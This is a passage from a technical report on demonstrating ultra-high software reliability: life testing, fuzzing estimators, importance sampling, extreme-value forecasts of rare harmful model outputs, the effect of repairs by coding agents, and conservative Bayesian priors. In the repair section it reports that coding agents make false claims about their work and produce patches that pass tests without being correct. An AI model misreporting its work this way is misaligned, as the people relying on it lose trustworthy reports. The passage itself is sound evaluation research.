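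Mixing models also led the system to reject fewer correct programs. With the threshold set to let through 5% of wrong programs, the system accepted 72% of the correct ones, compared with 40% when all the programs came from Qwen3-8B. If half of the programs are wrong, however, about 6.5% of those accepted at this threshold will still be wrong.

The error levels in these experiments are far from high-stakes targets. Selective code generation reached an error rate of 22% on APPS, and RisCoSet missed about 8% of the time with most of the code removed. Functional clustering made no errors, but its sample was too small to support a limit below 8.7%. The models were mostly old or small, and a current agent would have fewer wrong answers to screen out. But a better agent doesn't reduce the number of graded tasks that a strict limit requires. To show that at most one answer in 10,000 is wrong, a tester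 needs about 30,000 answers without an error. If the system answers 65% of tasks, the calibration set must contain about 46,000. Even then, the result would limit the share of answers that are wrong, not how often any one program fails.

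## Testing a finished program for very rare failures

The braking controller in the earlier examples must fail no more than once in a billion hours. The most direct way to check this is *life testing*, in which engineers run copies of a system under real operating conditions and record when they fail. In 1993 Butler and Finelli calculated how long this would take for software treated as a *black box*, meaning testers see its inputs and outputs but not its code. They concluded that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

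### How long a life test takes

Butler and Finelli's example is a system that may fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour missions, a limit ten times stricter than the braking controller's. Setting 1 − e^(−Kpt), the chance of failing within t hours, to 10⁻⁹ and solving for p, the failure probability per input, gives

p = −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) / (Kt).

At ten inputs per second, K is 36,000 inputs per hour and p is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one failure in 360 trillion inputs. A program exactly at the limit runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails.

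If a program fails at the limit of 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour, testers running n copies at once will wait an average of 10¹⁰/n hours for the first failure. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this limit, they must run the copies for about three times that long without a failure, by the rule of three.

| Copies | Average wait for the first failure | Failure-free test for 95% confidence |
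|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 3.4 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 342,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years | 34,200 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 342 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 years | 3.4 years |

Butler and Finelli considered tests with up to 10,000 copies of a system. That was far more than they thought realistic, because fault-tolerant control systems cost so much that a test can rarely include more than ten.

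Even a test that ran until the first failure would give a poor estimate of the failure rate. A program that exactly meets the limit has nearly a 10% chance of failing within the first tenth of its average time to failure, which would make it look at least ten times worse than it is. Butler and Finelli also considered two other methods, predicting reliability from a program's repair history and running several versions of the program together, and found that both still require impractical amounts of testing.

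Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They considered evidence besides testing, including models of a system's structure and records of good engineering practice. They argued that combining such evidence can raise the level of reliability engineers can demonstrate, but not enough to meet ultra-high requirements.

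### Programs that rarely have to act

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use and that testers can run much faster. On average, it takes 1/p inputs to reach a failure. If running and checking each one takes time R, the expected test time is

R/p ≈ RKt/P,

where P is the permitted chance of failure in t hours. The test time is proportional to K, the rate at which inputs arrive in real use. Butler and Finelli held R at a tenth of a second, kept the one-in-a-billion requirement, and varied K.

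| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

This makes a big difference under IEC 61508. For an emergency shutdown system, SIL 4 requires a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand, which testers can demonstrate with about 30,000 demands and no failures. If each demand takes a tenth of a second to simulate, the test takes 50 minutes. If each is an hour-long incident that has to run in real time, 100 copies running in parallel need 12.5 days. For a braking controller, SIL 4 requires fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. One copy would have to run for 34,000 years to demonstrate that.

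Few systems qualify for the exception. Testers can't choose K, and a digital flight controller needs at least about ten inputs per second. Slower systems usually do more computing for each input, so R tends to grow as K shrinks. Testers must also check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it. If a shutdown system acts once a year, ten plants will produce only 100 real demands in a decade, which provide little information for designing 30,000 realistic test demands.

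### A million simulated copies

Computing is now much cheaper than it was in 1993, and copying a program costs far less than building another flight computer. A million simulated copies would accumulate the 3 × 10¹⁰ hours in Butler and Finelli's example in 3.4 years. The braking controller needs a tenth as many hours, so its test would take 125 days. In the car, the controller repeats its calculation every tenth of a second. If a processor can do that calculation in a millisecond, the test could run 100 times faster and finish in 30 hours. At an assumed one cent per copy per hour, it would cost $300,000, plus the cost of simulating the car. Running time alone therefore no longer rules out such a test for software that can run in a simulator.

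Making the inputs realistic is harder. Suppose a combination of sensor faults occurs once in ten million hours of real driving, and the controller fails every time. Its failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit. If the simulator's designers didn't think of this combination, the controller could complete three billion simulated hours without a failure. To support the claim, testers need good reason to believe that everything missing from the simulator would cause less than one failure in a billion hours. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that assessments of autonomous vehicles need the probabilities of scenarios as well as a list of them, and that the demand frequencies used for safety software must be justified for its particular plant and mission.

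Dividing the test among many short runs can also miss faults. A 32-bit millisecond counter overflows after 49.7 days. The overflow may cause a failure in a system that stays on for months, but a billion one-hour tests would never trigger it.

The test also needs an oracle, a way to tell whether the output is correct, for every run. In three billion hours the controller produces about 10¹⁴ outputs, far too many for people to check. If an automatic checker wrongly rejects one correct output in a trillion, engineers will have about 100 false alarms to investigate. Detecting a crash is easy, but checking the braking force requires a second way to calculate it, which may contain the same mistake as the first.

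Finally, a simulated copy lacks the car's hardware. It may run on a different processor, and a simulation that runs faster than real time changes the relative timing of signals. A failure that occurs only if two signals arrive within a microsecond of each other may therefore never appear. Testing on the real hardware would include these effects, but every copy would cost money and couldn't run faster than real time.

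These problems are much smaller for some other programs. A file-compression routine has no deadlines, and decompressing its output shows whether it matches the original file. With 1,000 processors each running 1,000 tests per second, three billion tests take 50 minutes. If none fails, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the routine fails on at most one file in a billion, provided the test files are independent random draws from the files people will compress.

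### Estimating what fuzzing has missed

Several methods try to get more out of a test than a count of failures. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, adapted one from ecology to fuzzing. A biologist who has caught many insect species only once can expect to find more species by continuing to look. Böhme treats each input as an insect and the path it takes through the code as its species. The chance that the next input takes a new path is roughly

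U ≈ f₁/n,

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of paths that exactly one of them took. This is the *Good–Turing estimator*. To see why it works, imagine setting aside one of the n inputs and treating it as the next one. It would be a discovery only if none of the others had taken its path, which is true of f₁ of the n inputs.

Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files. He also used a tool that makes the program crash when it mishandles memory. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so U was about 7 × 10⁻⁶. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and U was about 8 × 10⁻⁷. The program never crashed. Since Böhme counts a new kind of crash as a new species, U is also an estimated upper bound on the chance that the next input causes one.

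For crashes alone, however, the rule of three gives a stronger result. If the inputs were independent, running 124.8 million of them without a crash would show with 95% confidence that the crash probability is at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, about a thirtieth of U. U is useful mainly as a measure of how much of the program's behavior the fuzzer has not yet triggered, which helps a tester decide whether to continue.

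Both calculations assume that every input is an independent draw from the same distribution, but AFL's inputs are not. AFL is a *greybox* fuzzer, which keeps inputs that reach new code and alters them further, so each discovery changes what it will try next. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for independent inputs substantially underestimate the risk for greybox fuzzers. An engineer who relies on them may end a test that should have run orders of magnitude longer.

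A related formula estimates the number of undiscovered paths as about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. After 24 hours, f₂ was 42, so the estimate was about 107 undiscovered paths. AFL found about 300 more by the end of the week.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, addressed a different error, which arises when testers count blocks of code instead of whole paths, because a single run can reach many new blocks. In their illustration, the hundredth run enters a rarely used part of a program and raises the number of blocks seen once from 4 to 1,021. Good–Turing then gives an estimate of 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one block seen only once. Three of the 100 runs do, so their estimate is 3%.

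They tested this on eight programs with fuzzing that doesn't learn from its results. For the database SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell to one in 1,000 after an average of 6.4 minutes. Their estimate reached that level after 7.2 minutes, while the Good–Turing estimate took almost six hours. On four other programs with known bugs, their estimates were still tens to hundreds of times higher than the actual chance of finding another bug, because most new code contains no bug.

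The chance of reaching new code remained difficult to estimate in greybox fuzzing. An earlier correction for the method's changing inputs underestimated this chance by a factor of at least 100 on every program. Lee and Böhme's correction overestimated it by a factor of about 33 on average, which is safer but imprecise.

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate, in the proportions it generates them. Users open photographs rather than randomly damaged image files, so the failure probability in real use could be higher or lower. A fuzzer that detects only crashes will also miss cases where the program displays the wrong picture.

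### Making rare conditions common

*Importance sampling* deliberately tests rare conditions more often than they occur in real use, then corrects for the difference. Let u(x) be the probability of input x in real use and v(x) its probability in the test. The estimated failure probability is

(1/N) × Σ u(x)/v(x),

where N is the number of tests and the sum covers only those that fail.

For example, suppose the braking controller fails only when a wheel sensor drops out and the car also rolls backwards on ice. If these conditions are independent and each occurs on one trip in 10,000, the failure probability is 10⁻⁸ per trip. Ordinary testing would find one failure per 100 million trips on average. A tester can instead simulate each condition independently on half of the trips, so that both occur on a quarter of them. Each failure then gets a weight of 10⁻⁸/0.25, or 4 × 10⁻⁸. If 2,500 of 10,000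 simulated trips fail, the estimate is 2,500 × 4 × 10⁻⁸ / 10,000, or 10⁻⁸, with a standard error of about 2% of that value.

The estimate is accurate only if the tester made every important cause of failure common enough to appear in the simulation. Suppose the controller also fails whenever the battery voltage drops sharply, which happens on one trip in a million, and the tester left that probability unchanged. There is a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 simulated trips will include a voltage drop. The tester will then report 10⁻⁸ with a small standard error, although the true failure probability is about 100 times higher.

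Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) show in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that general-purpose methods can seriously underestimate a rare event's probability without standard diagnostic checks detecting a problem. Their own method trains a neural network to mark out a region containing every failing input, along with some safe ones if necessary, and calculates an upper bound on the probability that an input falls in that region. To guarantee that the region leaves out no failures, they assume that if an input causes a failure, raising any of its values will also cause one. This assumption may suit some physical hazards, but many software faults violate it, as when a program mishandles the number 65,536 but works correctly with 65,537.

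In theory, the best test distribution for importance sampling contains only failing inputs, in proportion to how often they occur in real use, but testers could build it only if they already knew where all the failures were. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) identifies choosing a good distribution as the method's key challenge.

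Importance sampling can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed when the search for failures goes well. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often small language models would produce particular words or word fragments. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model runs, and importance sampling gave the best estimates.

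Their search used gradients, which show how changing part of the input would make the target output more or less likely. An ordinary program that either passes or fails provides no such guidance. Wu and Hilton also note that if the search can't find an input that produces the rare output, the method will probably estimate zero.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme-value theory describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample gets bigger. Hydrologists can use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from only a few decades of records. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied it to harmful answers from AI models.

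Their method relies on the fact that an AI model's answers are partly random. A query may never have produced a harmful answer in testing and still have a measurable probability, s, of producing one. Jones and colleagues convert s into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln s), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b.

Here 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer queries. The formula implies that −log s shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

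Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, s is 10⁻⁸ for the query at the top 1% mark and 10⁻⁶ at the top 0.1% mark. The exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor twice more gives 4.5 and then about 3.4, so the most dangerous of 100,000 queries should have an s of about 10⁻³·⁴, or 0.04%, which is far higher than for any query in the test.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, used a small group of queries to forecast the highest probability in a large group, and compared the forecast with the actual highest probability. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the group sizes and models, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was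 a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

The forecasts assume that the line stays straight beyond the data and that future queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations up to a factor of 1,000 but did not examine changes in the kinds of queries. Each forecast also relies on only ten high scores, so a different sample can change it noticeably.

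This method suits a coding agent better than a program it has written. The agent has some chance of making a particular mistake each time it attempts a task, but a deterministic program either fails on a given input and state or doesn't. To use extreme-value theory on the program, a tester needs another measure of how close each run came to failing, such as the time left before a deadline. If the worst delay grows steadily with the number of runs, the tester can estimate how often the program will be late.

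*Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) uses the largest difference a fuzzer has found so far in a program's behavior on similar inputs to estimate the risk of a larger one if the fuzzer continues. This works only if small differences help predict large ones. The program that fails only at 65,536 may give perfect answers for every other number, so its tester would have no near misses from which to predict the failure.

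## What each repair does to the evidence

When a test reveals a fault, the developers or a coding agent will normally repair it. The earlier test results are from the program before the repair, and how far they apply to the repaired program depends on how good the repair was.

### Finding the fault, removing it and breaking nothing else

To repair code reliably, an agent must find the fault, remove its cause and leave everything else working. Each of these abilities needs its own measure, because an agent can be good at one and poor at another.

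| Part of the repair | Measure |
|---|---|
| Finding the fault | Share of wrong programs the agent recognizes as wrong, and share of correct ones it wrongly rejects |
| Removing the cause | Share of repairs that pass tests of the faulty behavior that the agent has not seen |
| Breaking nothing else | Regression rate, the share of repairs after which something that used to work fails |

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured all three for current models. They tested whether ten models could find faults by giving each one 2,180 finished pieces of code to review, half of them wrong. The models' verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

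The models fixed more failures when somebody else found them. After a message saying only that verification had failed, they fixed 28% to 60% of the newly failing tests in one round, compared with 8% to 30% without the message. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, sending the message up to eight times raised the share of failures repaired from about 30% to between 54% and 59%. A single message naming the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message. But when the models got one chance to repair each failure, the share of projects in which they broke a working test rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

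Reporting the measures separately shows where an agent needs to improve. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes a repair agent that left 126 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified unsolved. Its main weakness is fixing the reported problem, which its patch failed to do in 115 of those cases. In six others the patch broke a test that had passed, and the remaining five had no recorded result.

A patch that passes is also weak evidence that the agent understood the fault. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) counted the false claims that agents made about their task and the code. Runs that ended in a passing patch averaged 17.9 false claims, and failed runs averaged 25.2. Agents sometimes noticed their mistakes and recovered, but some false claims led to faults that the tests missed.

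### Patches that only pass the tests

Researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes the available tests, and *correct* if it does what the software's users need. The 68 wrong patches that PatchDiff exposed with the developers' other tests were plausible but not correct. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites a study of seven repair systems on an easier version of the benchmark. In that study, 12.75% of patches passed the tests but were wrong, and another 14.74% lacked part of the fix.

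Debugging against a fixed set of tests can widen the gap. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports an experiment with 449 repair tasks from the TDD-Bench Verified benchmark. One tool wrote a first patch for each task, and another wrote tests. The model then revised its patches using the results of these tests, while the benchmark's own tests stayed hidden.

| Model and stage | Patches that passed the generated tests | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
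|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first patch | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o, first patch | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

For each model, revision added 22 patches that passed the generated tests, but the number that also passed the hidden tests rose by only eight or nine. Both models are old, and hidden tests can be wrong, so the percentages may not hold for current agents. The experiment still shows why a test that guided a repair isn't independent evidence that the repair worked.

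Stronger tests find more wrong patches. The tests that SWE-ABS added to SWE-bench Verified rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. The SWE-ABS researchers first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the official fix. *Decided or Open?* (2026) points out that a leaderboard score that counts every unrefuted patch as correct is a best case, since further valid refutations can only lower it.

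Tests that prevent regressions can also interfere with a repair, because tests generated from a faulty program may require the behavior that the patch has to change. A tool called UnsatGuided generates extra tests from the existing program and requires the patch to pass them. It reduced regressions in 16 of 19 relevant cases, but it improved incomplete repairs in only two cases and made them worse in two others.

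### Restarting the count

The simplest response to a repair is to discard the old results and test the new version from scratch. Littlewood and Wright examined this rule in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997), after discussions about software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The plant's owner offered to show that the software failed on at most one demand in 1,000, at 99% confidence, which takes 4,603 demands without a failure.

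Littlewood and Wright objected that restarting the test after a repair discards unfavorable evidence. An early failure suggests that the program is poor and may have other faults. If the failure still counts after the repair, their Bayesian calculation requires 6,635 demands in total. A program that failed on its 1,000th demand would therefore need 5,635 more failure-free demands, about 1,000 more than a restart requires. A program that failed on its 4,602nd would need only 2,033 more.

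They preferred a rule based on a prediction, such as a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. The program must first pass 4,602 demands without a failure. If it fails one, it must then pass at least 4,627 more, however late the failure came. Under this rule, every failure makes the next test longer.

None of these rules gives credit for removing the fault, because nobody knows how much it contributed to the failure probability. But Littlewood and Wright admit that their own rules are too generous in assuming that the repair did not make the program worse, since a bad repair could make it worse by any amount.

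Restarting avoids that assumption because it uses only tests of the new version, but each new version is another chance to pass by luck. A developer who expects up to ten versions must divide the permitted 1% error among them, as when testing several agents, which raises the length of each test from 4,603 demands to 6,905.

### Arguing that the change is confined

Developers can keep some of the old evidence if they can show that a repair affects only part of the program's behavior. Suppose a program handles 2,995 demands without a failure, which gives 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most 0.1%. A reviewer then notices a fault, and an agent repairs it. In the logs, only 1% of demands use the changed code.

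Suppose a repair affects only 1% of demands, and earlier tests showed that the other 99% contribute at most 0.1% to the failure probability. That limit still holds if the program behaves exactly as before on the 99%. The tester then draws 299 new demands from the affected 1%, and the program passes them all. It therefore fails on at most 1% of the affected demands, which adds at most 0.01 × 1% = 0.01% to the failure probability. The new limit is 0.11%, and reaching it takes a tenth of the tests that a restart would need. The 0.1% and 1% limits each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 90%.

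The weak point is the assumption that everything else behaves as before. The new code may change data that other parts of the program read, or run slowly enough to make them miss a deadline. A tester can check this by running the old and new versions on the same inputs. The outputs should match except where the repair was meant to change them, so the comparison needs no oracle and a computer can do it millions of times. Three million random inputs without an unexpected difference would show with 95% confidence that the repair unintentionally changes at most one result in a million. The comparison can't reveal faults that both versions share, and as in any simulation, the inputs and timing may be unrealistic.

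### Modelling the improvement

A *reliability growth model* tries to give credit for repairs. The analyst fits a curve to the failure rates of successive versions and uses it to predict the rate of the latest one, without testing that version separately. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. For a program called A1, the fitted line was

ln p = 0.2358 − 1.415 × (number of faults removed),

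so each repair should divide the failure probability by e^1.415, or about 4.1.

| Faults removed | Measured failures per input | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.0026 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.0021 | 0.0044 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
| 6 | 0.00077 | 0.00026 |

Butler and Finelli then found that the line would reach their target of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input after developers removed 23 faults. Failures would be so rare by the end that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 10¹⁴ inputs, or 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These times are shorter than the million-year life test for the same target, but still impractical.

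The prediction is also fragile, because it extrapolates a line fitted to six points over another eleven powers of ten. The last four measurements fall by a factor of only about 1.5 per repair. A line fitted to those four alone predicts that about 68 faults must be removed, instead of 23.

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, calculate a worst case instead of fitting a curve. Consider a fault that causes λ failures per hour. The chance that it has not yet shown itself after t hours is e^(−λt), so if developers remove it at its first failure, it contributes λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate at that time. This is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et). A more frequent fault has probably gone by then, and a rarer one does less harm. With N faults at the start, the expected failure rate is therefore at most

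N / (et).

To use this formula, a developer needs an estimate of N. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, reports that he and three other specialists agreed that good practice leaves less than one fault per thousand lines. A braking controller with 10,000 lines might then have ten. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion hours would take 10/(e × 10⁻⁹), or 3.7 billion hours, slightly more than the three billion hours required when the finished program is tested without failure.

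Bishop and Bloomfield's bound and most growth models assume that repairs work. The US National Academies consider growth models of "at best, limited use" for predicting software reliability, mainly because repairs sometimes introduce new faults and make the software less reliable.

### Repairing rare faults

How much a repair improves reliability depends on how often the fault caused failures. Adams (1984), in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, studied faults that customers reported in IBM software between 1975 and 1980. This study is the source of Littlewood's figure that about a third of the faults each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years. A fault that causes a failure every five years accounts for as many failures as 1,000 of these. A team that repaired 100 of the rare faults would prevent only one failure every 50 years.

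Adams found that most of the benefit came from removing a small number of frequent faults, which users encountered early in the software's life. Fixes could also introduce new faults. Adams concluded that, for most faults found later, the typical user should install the fix only after a problem occurs.

Repairing a fault that causes a failure once every 5,000 years prevents 0.0002 failures per year. Suppose the repair has a 2% chance of introducing a fault that causes a failure every five years. That adds an average of 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 failures per year, 20 times as many as the repair prevents. At a 2% chance, the repair is worthwhile only if the fault it might introduce would cause less than one failure per century.

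In *What do we know about software reliability?*, Jones (2020) notes that Adams's data set is tiny but still one of the few public ones that record how much customers used the software. The data set covers code that people wrote half a century ago, and faults in agents' code may follow a different pattern.

A single 5,000-year fault in the braking controller would cause about 23 failures per billion hours, when the limit is one. Rare faults matter little in ordinary software, but they can decide whether a program meets an ultra-high reliability target.

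### Many changes in a row

Small risks add up over a program's life. If each repair independently has a 2% chance of introducing an undetected fault, the chance that 50 repairs introduce none is

0.98⁵⁰ = 36%.

To make that chance 95%, the risk per repair must be at most about 0.1%. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take about 2,900 repairs with no new faults and an oracle that can find the faults ordinary tests miss.

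Cuadron and Gupta measured this in current agents. They turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests, with each request based on a real change by the developers. An agent received one request at a time, in a fresh conversation, and worked on the code as it stood after the previous request. After each request, hidden tests checked both the new behavior and everything the earlier requests had established. The agent never saw the results. Each model attempted every chain eight times.

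A chain passed if the final program passed all the tests. The strict version also required the agent to complete every request on the first try without making a passing test fail.

| Model | Passed | Passed strictly | Broke a working test | Risk of first failure per request, requests 1–5 | Same, requests 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
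| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 5.8% | 7.4% |
| Average of all ten | 51.4% | 39.6% | 35.2% | 3.7% | 5.3% |

The risk columns use each model's first attempt and count only chains that had not yet failed. On average, the risk rose from 3.7% per request at the start to about 5% after the fifth request, then changed little. Assuming a constant risk predicts the strict results fairly well, giving 39% for GPT-6 Astra compared with 36% measured on the first attempts. Five clean changes are therefore no reason to expect the sixth to be safer. The risk for a given project may even be rising, because the hardest chains tend to fail early and drop out of the calculation.

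After a first failure, the risk increased further. Cuadron and Gupta had models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' correct code and from code in which the agent had missed a mistake. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rose from 13.5% with correct code to 28.5% with faulty code, Kimi K3's from 5.6% to 25.0%, and Claude Fable 5's from 13.1% to 21.8%, though this last difference could be due to chance. The undetected mistake caused the increase, rather than AI authorship itself, since agents did almost as well with their own verified code as with the developers'.

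Breaking existing behavior was the most common type of first failure for every model. Usually the agent broke something it had built itself. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to extend functions it had added in an earlier request. It concluded that because they were new, it had no earlier behavior to preserve, and its redesign made two tests from the earlier request fail. The agents' own tests were a poor predictor of failure. Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but 8.3% of submissions made after a clean run failed the hidden checks, compared with 8.6% of all submissions.

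These rates probably overstate the agents' mistakes somewhat. When an AI judge reran doubtful cases, it attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures to hidden tests that were too strict or contradicted the request. Many of the projects are small, and the requests include changes other than bug repairs. But even if a sixth of the failures came from faulty tests, a risk of about 4% per change would leave only a 13% chance of making 50 changes without a failure.

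Checking each change before making the next one helps. When the agents learned that a request had failed and got one chance to repair it, the average share of chains that passed rose from 51% to 59%. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. An imperfect check can still help. In a trial with two models, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the share of completed chains by at most 2 percentage points.

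## Combining tests with earlier evidence

An assessor usually has evidence about a program besides its test results. The developers may have proved parts of it correct or kept the design very simple, or most of the code may have run for years in other products. If this evidence justifies some confidence before testing starts, the program needs fewer tests. Strict reliability targets require this earlier evidence, because testing alone would take too long.

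Bertolino and Strigini describe two extreme positions on critical software. The "statistical" view requires reliability claims to rest on realistic testing or operation, while the "perfectionist" view requires convincing signs that the software has no defects. Bayesian statistics can combine both kinds of evidence by including the belief that the software has no faults in a prior, then updating that prior with the test results.

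A program without faults never fails, however long it runs. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider a system that will face 10,000 independent demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will handle them all, an assessor would have to show that it fails on at most about one demand in 100,000. A 90% probability that it has no faults gives the same assurance for a lifetime of any length. Few people would accept that alone for an aircraft if there were a 10% chance of faults that could cause a failure on one flight in a hundred. The assessor therefore also needs tests to bound how often the program would fail if it did have faults.

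### Updating a Beta prior

In the ordinary Bayesian method, the assessor describes the failure probability p by a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. A program passes k demands with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, Beta(a, b + k), so each clean demand simply adds 1 to b. (Each failure would add 1 to a.) Earlier this distribution gave limits for benchmark scores, but it can also predict how a program will do in future. When a is 1, the chance that the next m demands are clean is

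(b + k) / (b + k + m).

With a uniform prior, b is also 1. If m equals k, the chance is barely above one half, the same 50:50 result Littlewood cites for hours of running. Other priors give very different answers.

| Prior | Chance of 1,000 more clean demands after the first 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 71% |
| Beta(1, 100,000) | 99.0% |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 99.3% |

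The high figures in the last two rows come almost entirely from the priors. Beta(1, 100,000) has the same effect as a uniform prior followed by 99,999 hypothetical failure-free demands. An assessor who chooses Beta(0.01, 1) is 87% sure before any test that the program fails less than once in a million demands.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated what prior an assessor would need to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program has an even chance of running for a million more. Before the test, an assessor with one such prior would already have given the program a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test would raise that only to 50%.

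Few experts could defend a whole curve of this kind. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and rarely finds out their true failure probabilities.

### The worst prior that fits

*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced, requires much less of the expert, who states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "there is a 90% chance that this program has no faults". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favorable result.

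Suppose the assessor holds this 90% belief and has no opinion about how often the program fails if it does have faults. The program then handles k demands without a failure. To find the worst-case chance that it handles k more, let q = (1 − p)ᵏ be the probability that a faulty program passes k demands. It passes 2k demands with probability q², and a perfect program always passes. The chance of k more clean demands is therefore

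(0.9 + 0.1q²) / (0.9 + 0.1q) = (9 + q²) / (9 + q).

This is 100% at both extremes. If q is 0, a faulty program could not have passed the test, and if q is 1, it will never fail. The minimum lies between them, where the derivative is zero:

q² + 18q − 9 = 0, so q = √90 − 9 ≈ 0.487.

At that point the fraction equals 2q, or about 97.4%. For k = 1,000, the corresponding p is about one failure in 1,390 demands. A program this faulty has a 49% chance of passing the test and a 51% chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000 demands.

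Spreading the 10% over several values of p can't produce a worse result. If q is the chance of passing the test at a given p, the average of q² is at least the square of the average of q. So for the same overall chance of passing the test, a spread can't lower the chance of passing again.

The 97.4% doesn't depend on k, only on how far ahead the assessor wants to predict relative to the length of the test.

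| Future demands, compared with clean tests | Worst-case chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 99.6% |
| The same number | 97.4% |
| Ten times as many | 92.7% |
| Unlimited | 90% |

A weaker starting belief still helps. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a car model whose safety system has a 50% chance of being free of faults. After a year without a failure across the whole fleet, the worst-case chance of another year without one is about 83%. With a starting belief of 99%, that chance would be 99.75%.

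They also warn that a seemingly cautious assumption can make an assessor overconfident. An assessor with the 90% belief might assume a uniform distribution for a faulty program's chance of failing on each demand, which implies that faulty programs fail on half of all demands on average. Almost any test would expose programs that bad, so passing 1,000 demands would leave the assessor 99.994% sure of passing 1,000 more. The worst-case chance of a failure in those next 1,000 demands is over 400 times higher than this method implies.

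The same reasoning works for hours of operation. With the flat prior used earlier, the braking controller had to run for about a billion hours before its chance of failing in the next hour fell to one in a billion. If we can justify a 90% belief that it has no dangerous faults, the worst-case calculation requires about 39 million hours. One copy would still need 4,500 years to run that long, but a fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, would accumulate those hours in 13 months.

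### Conservative for one claim only

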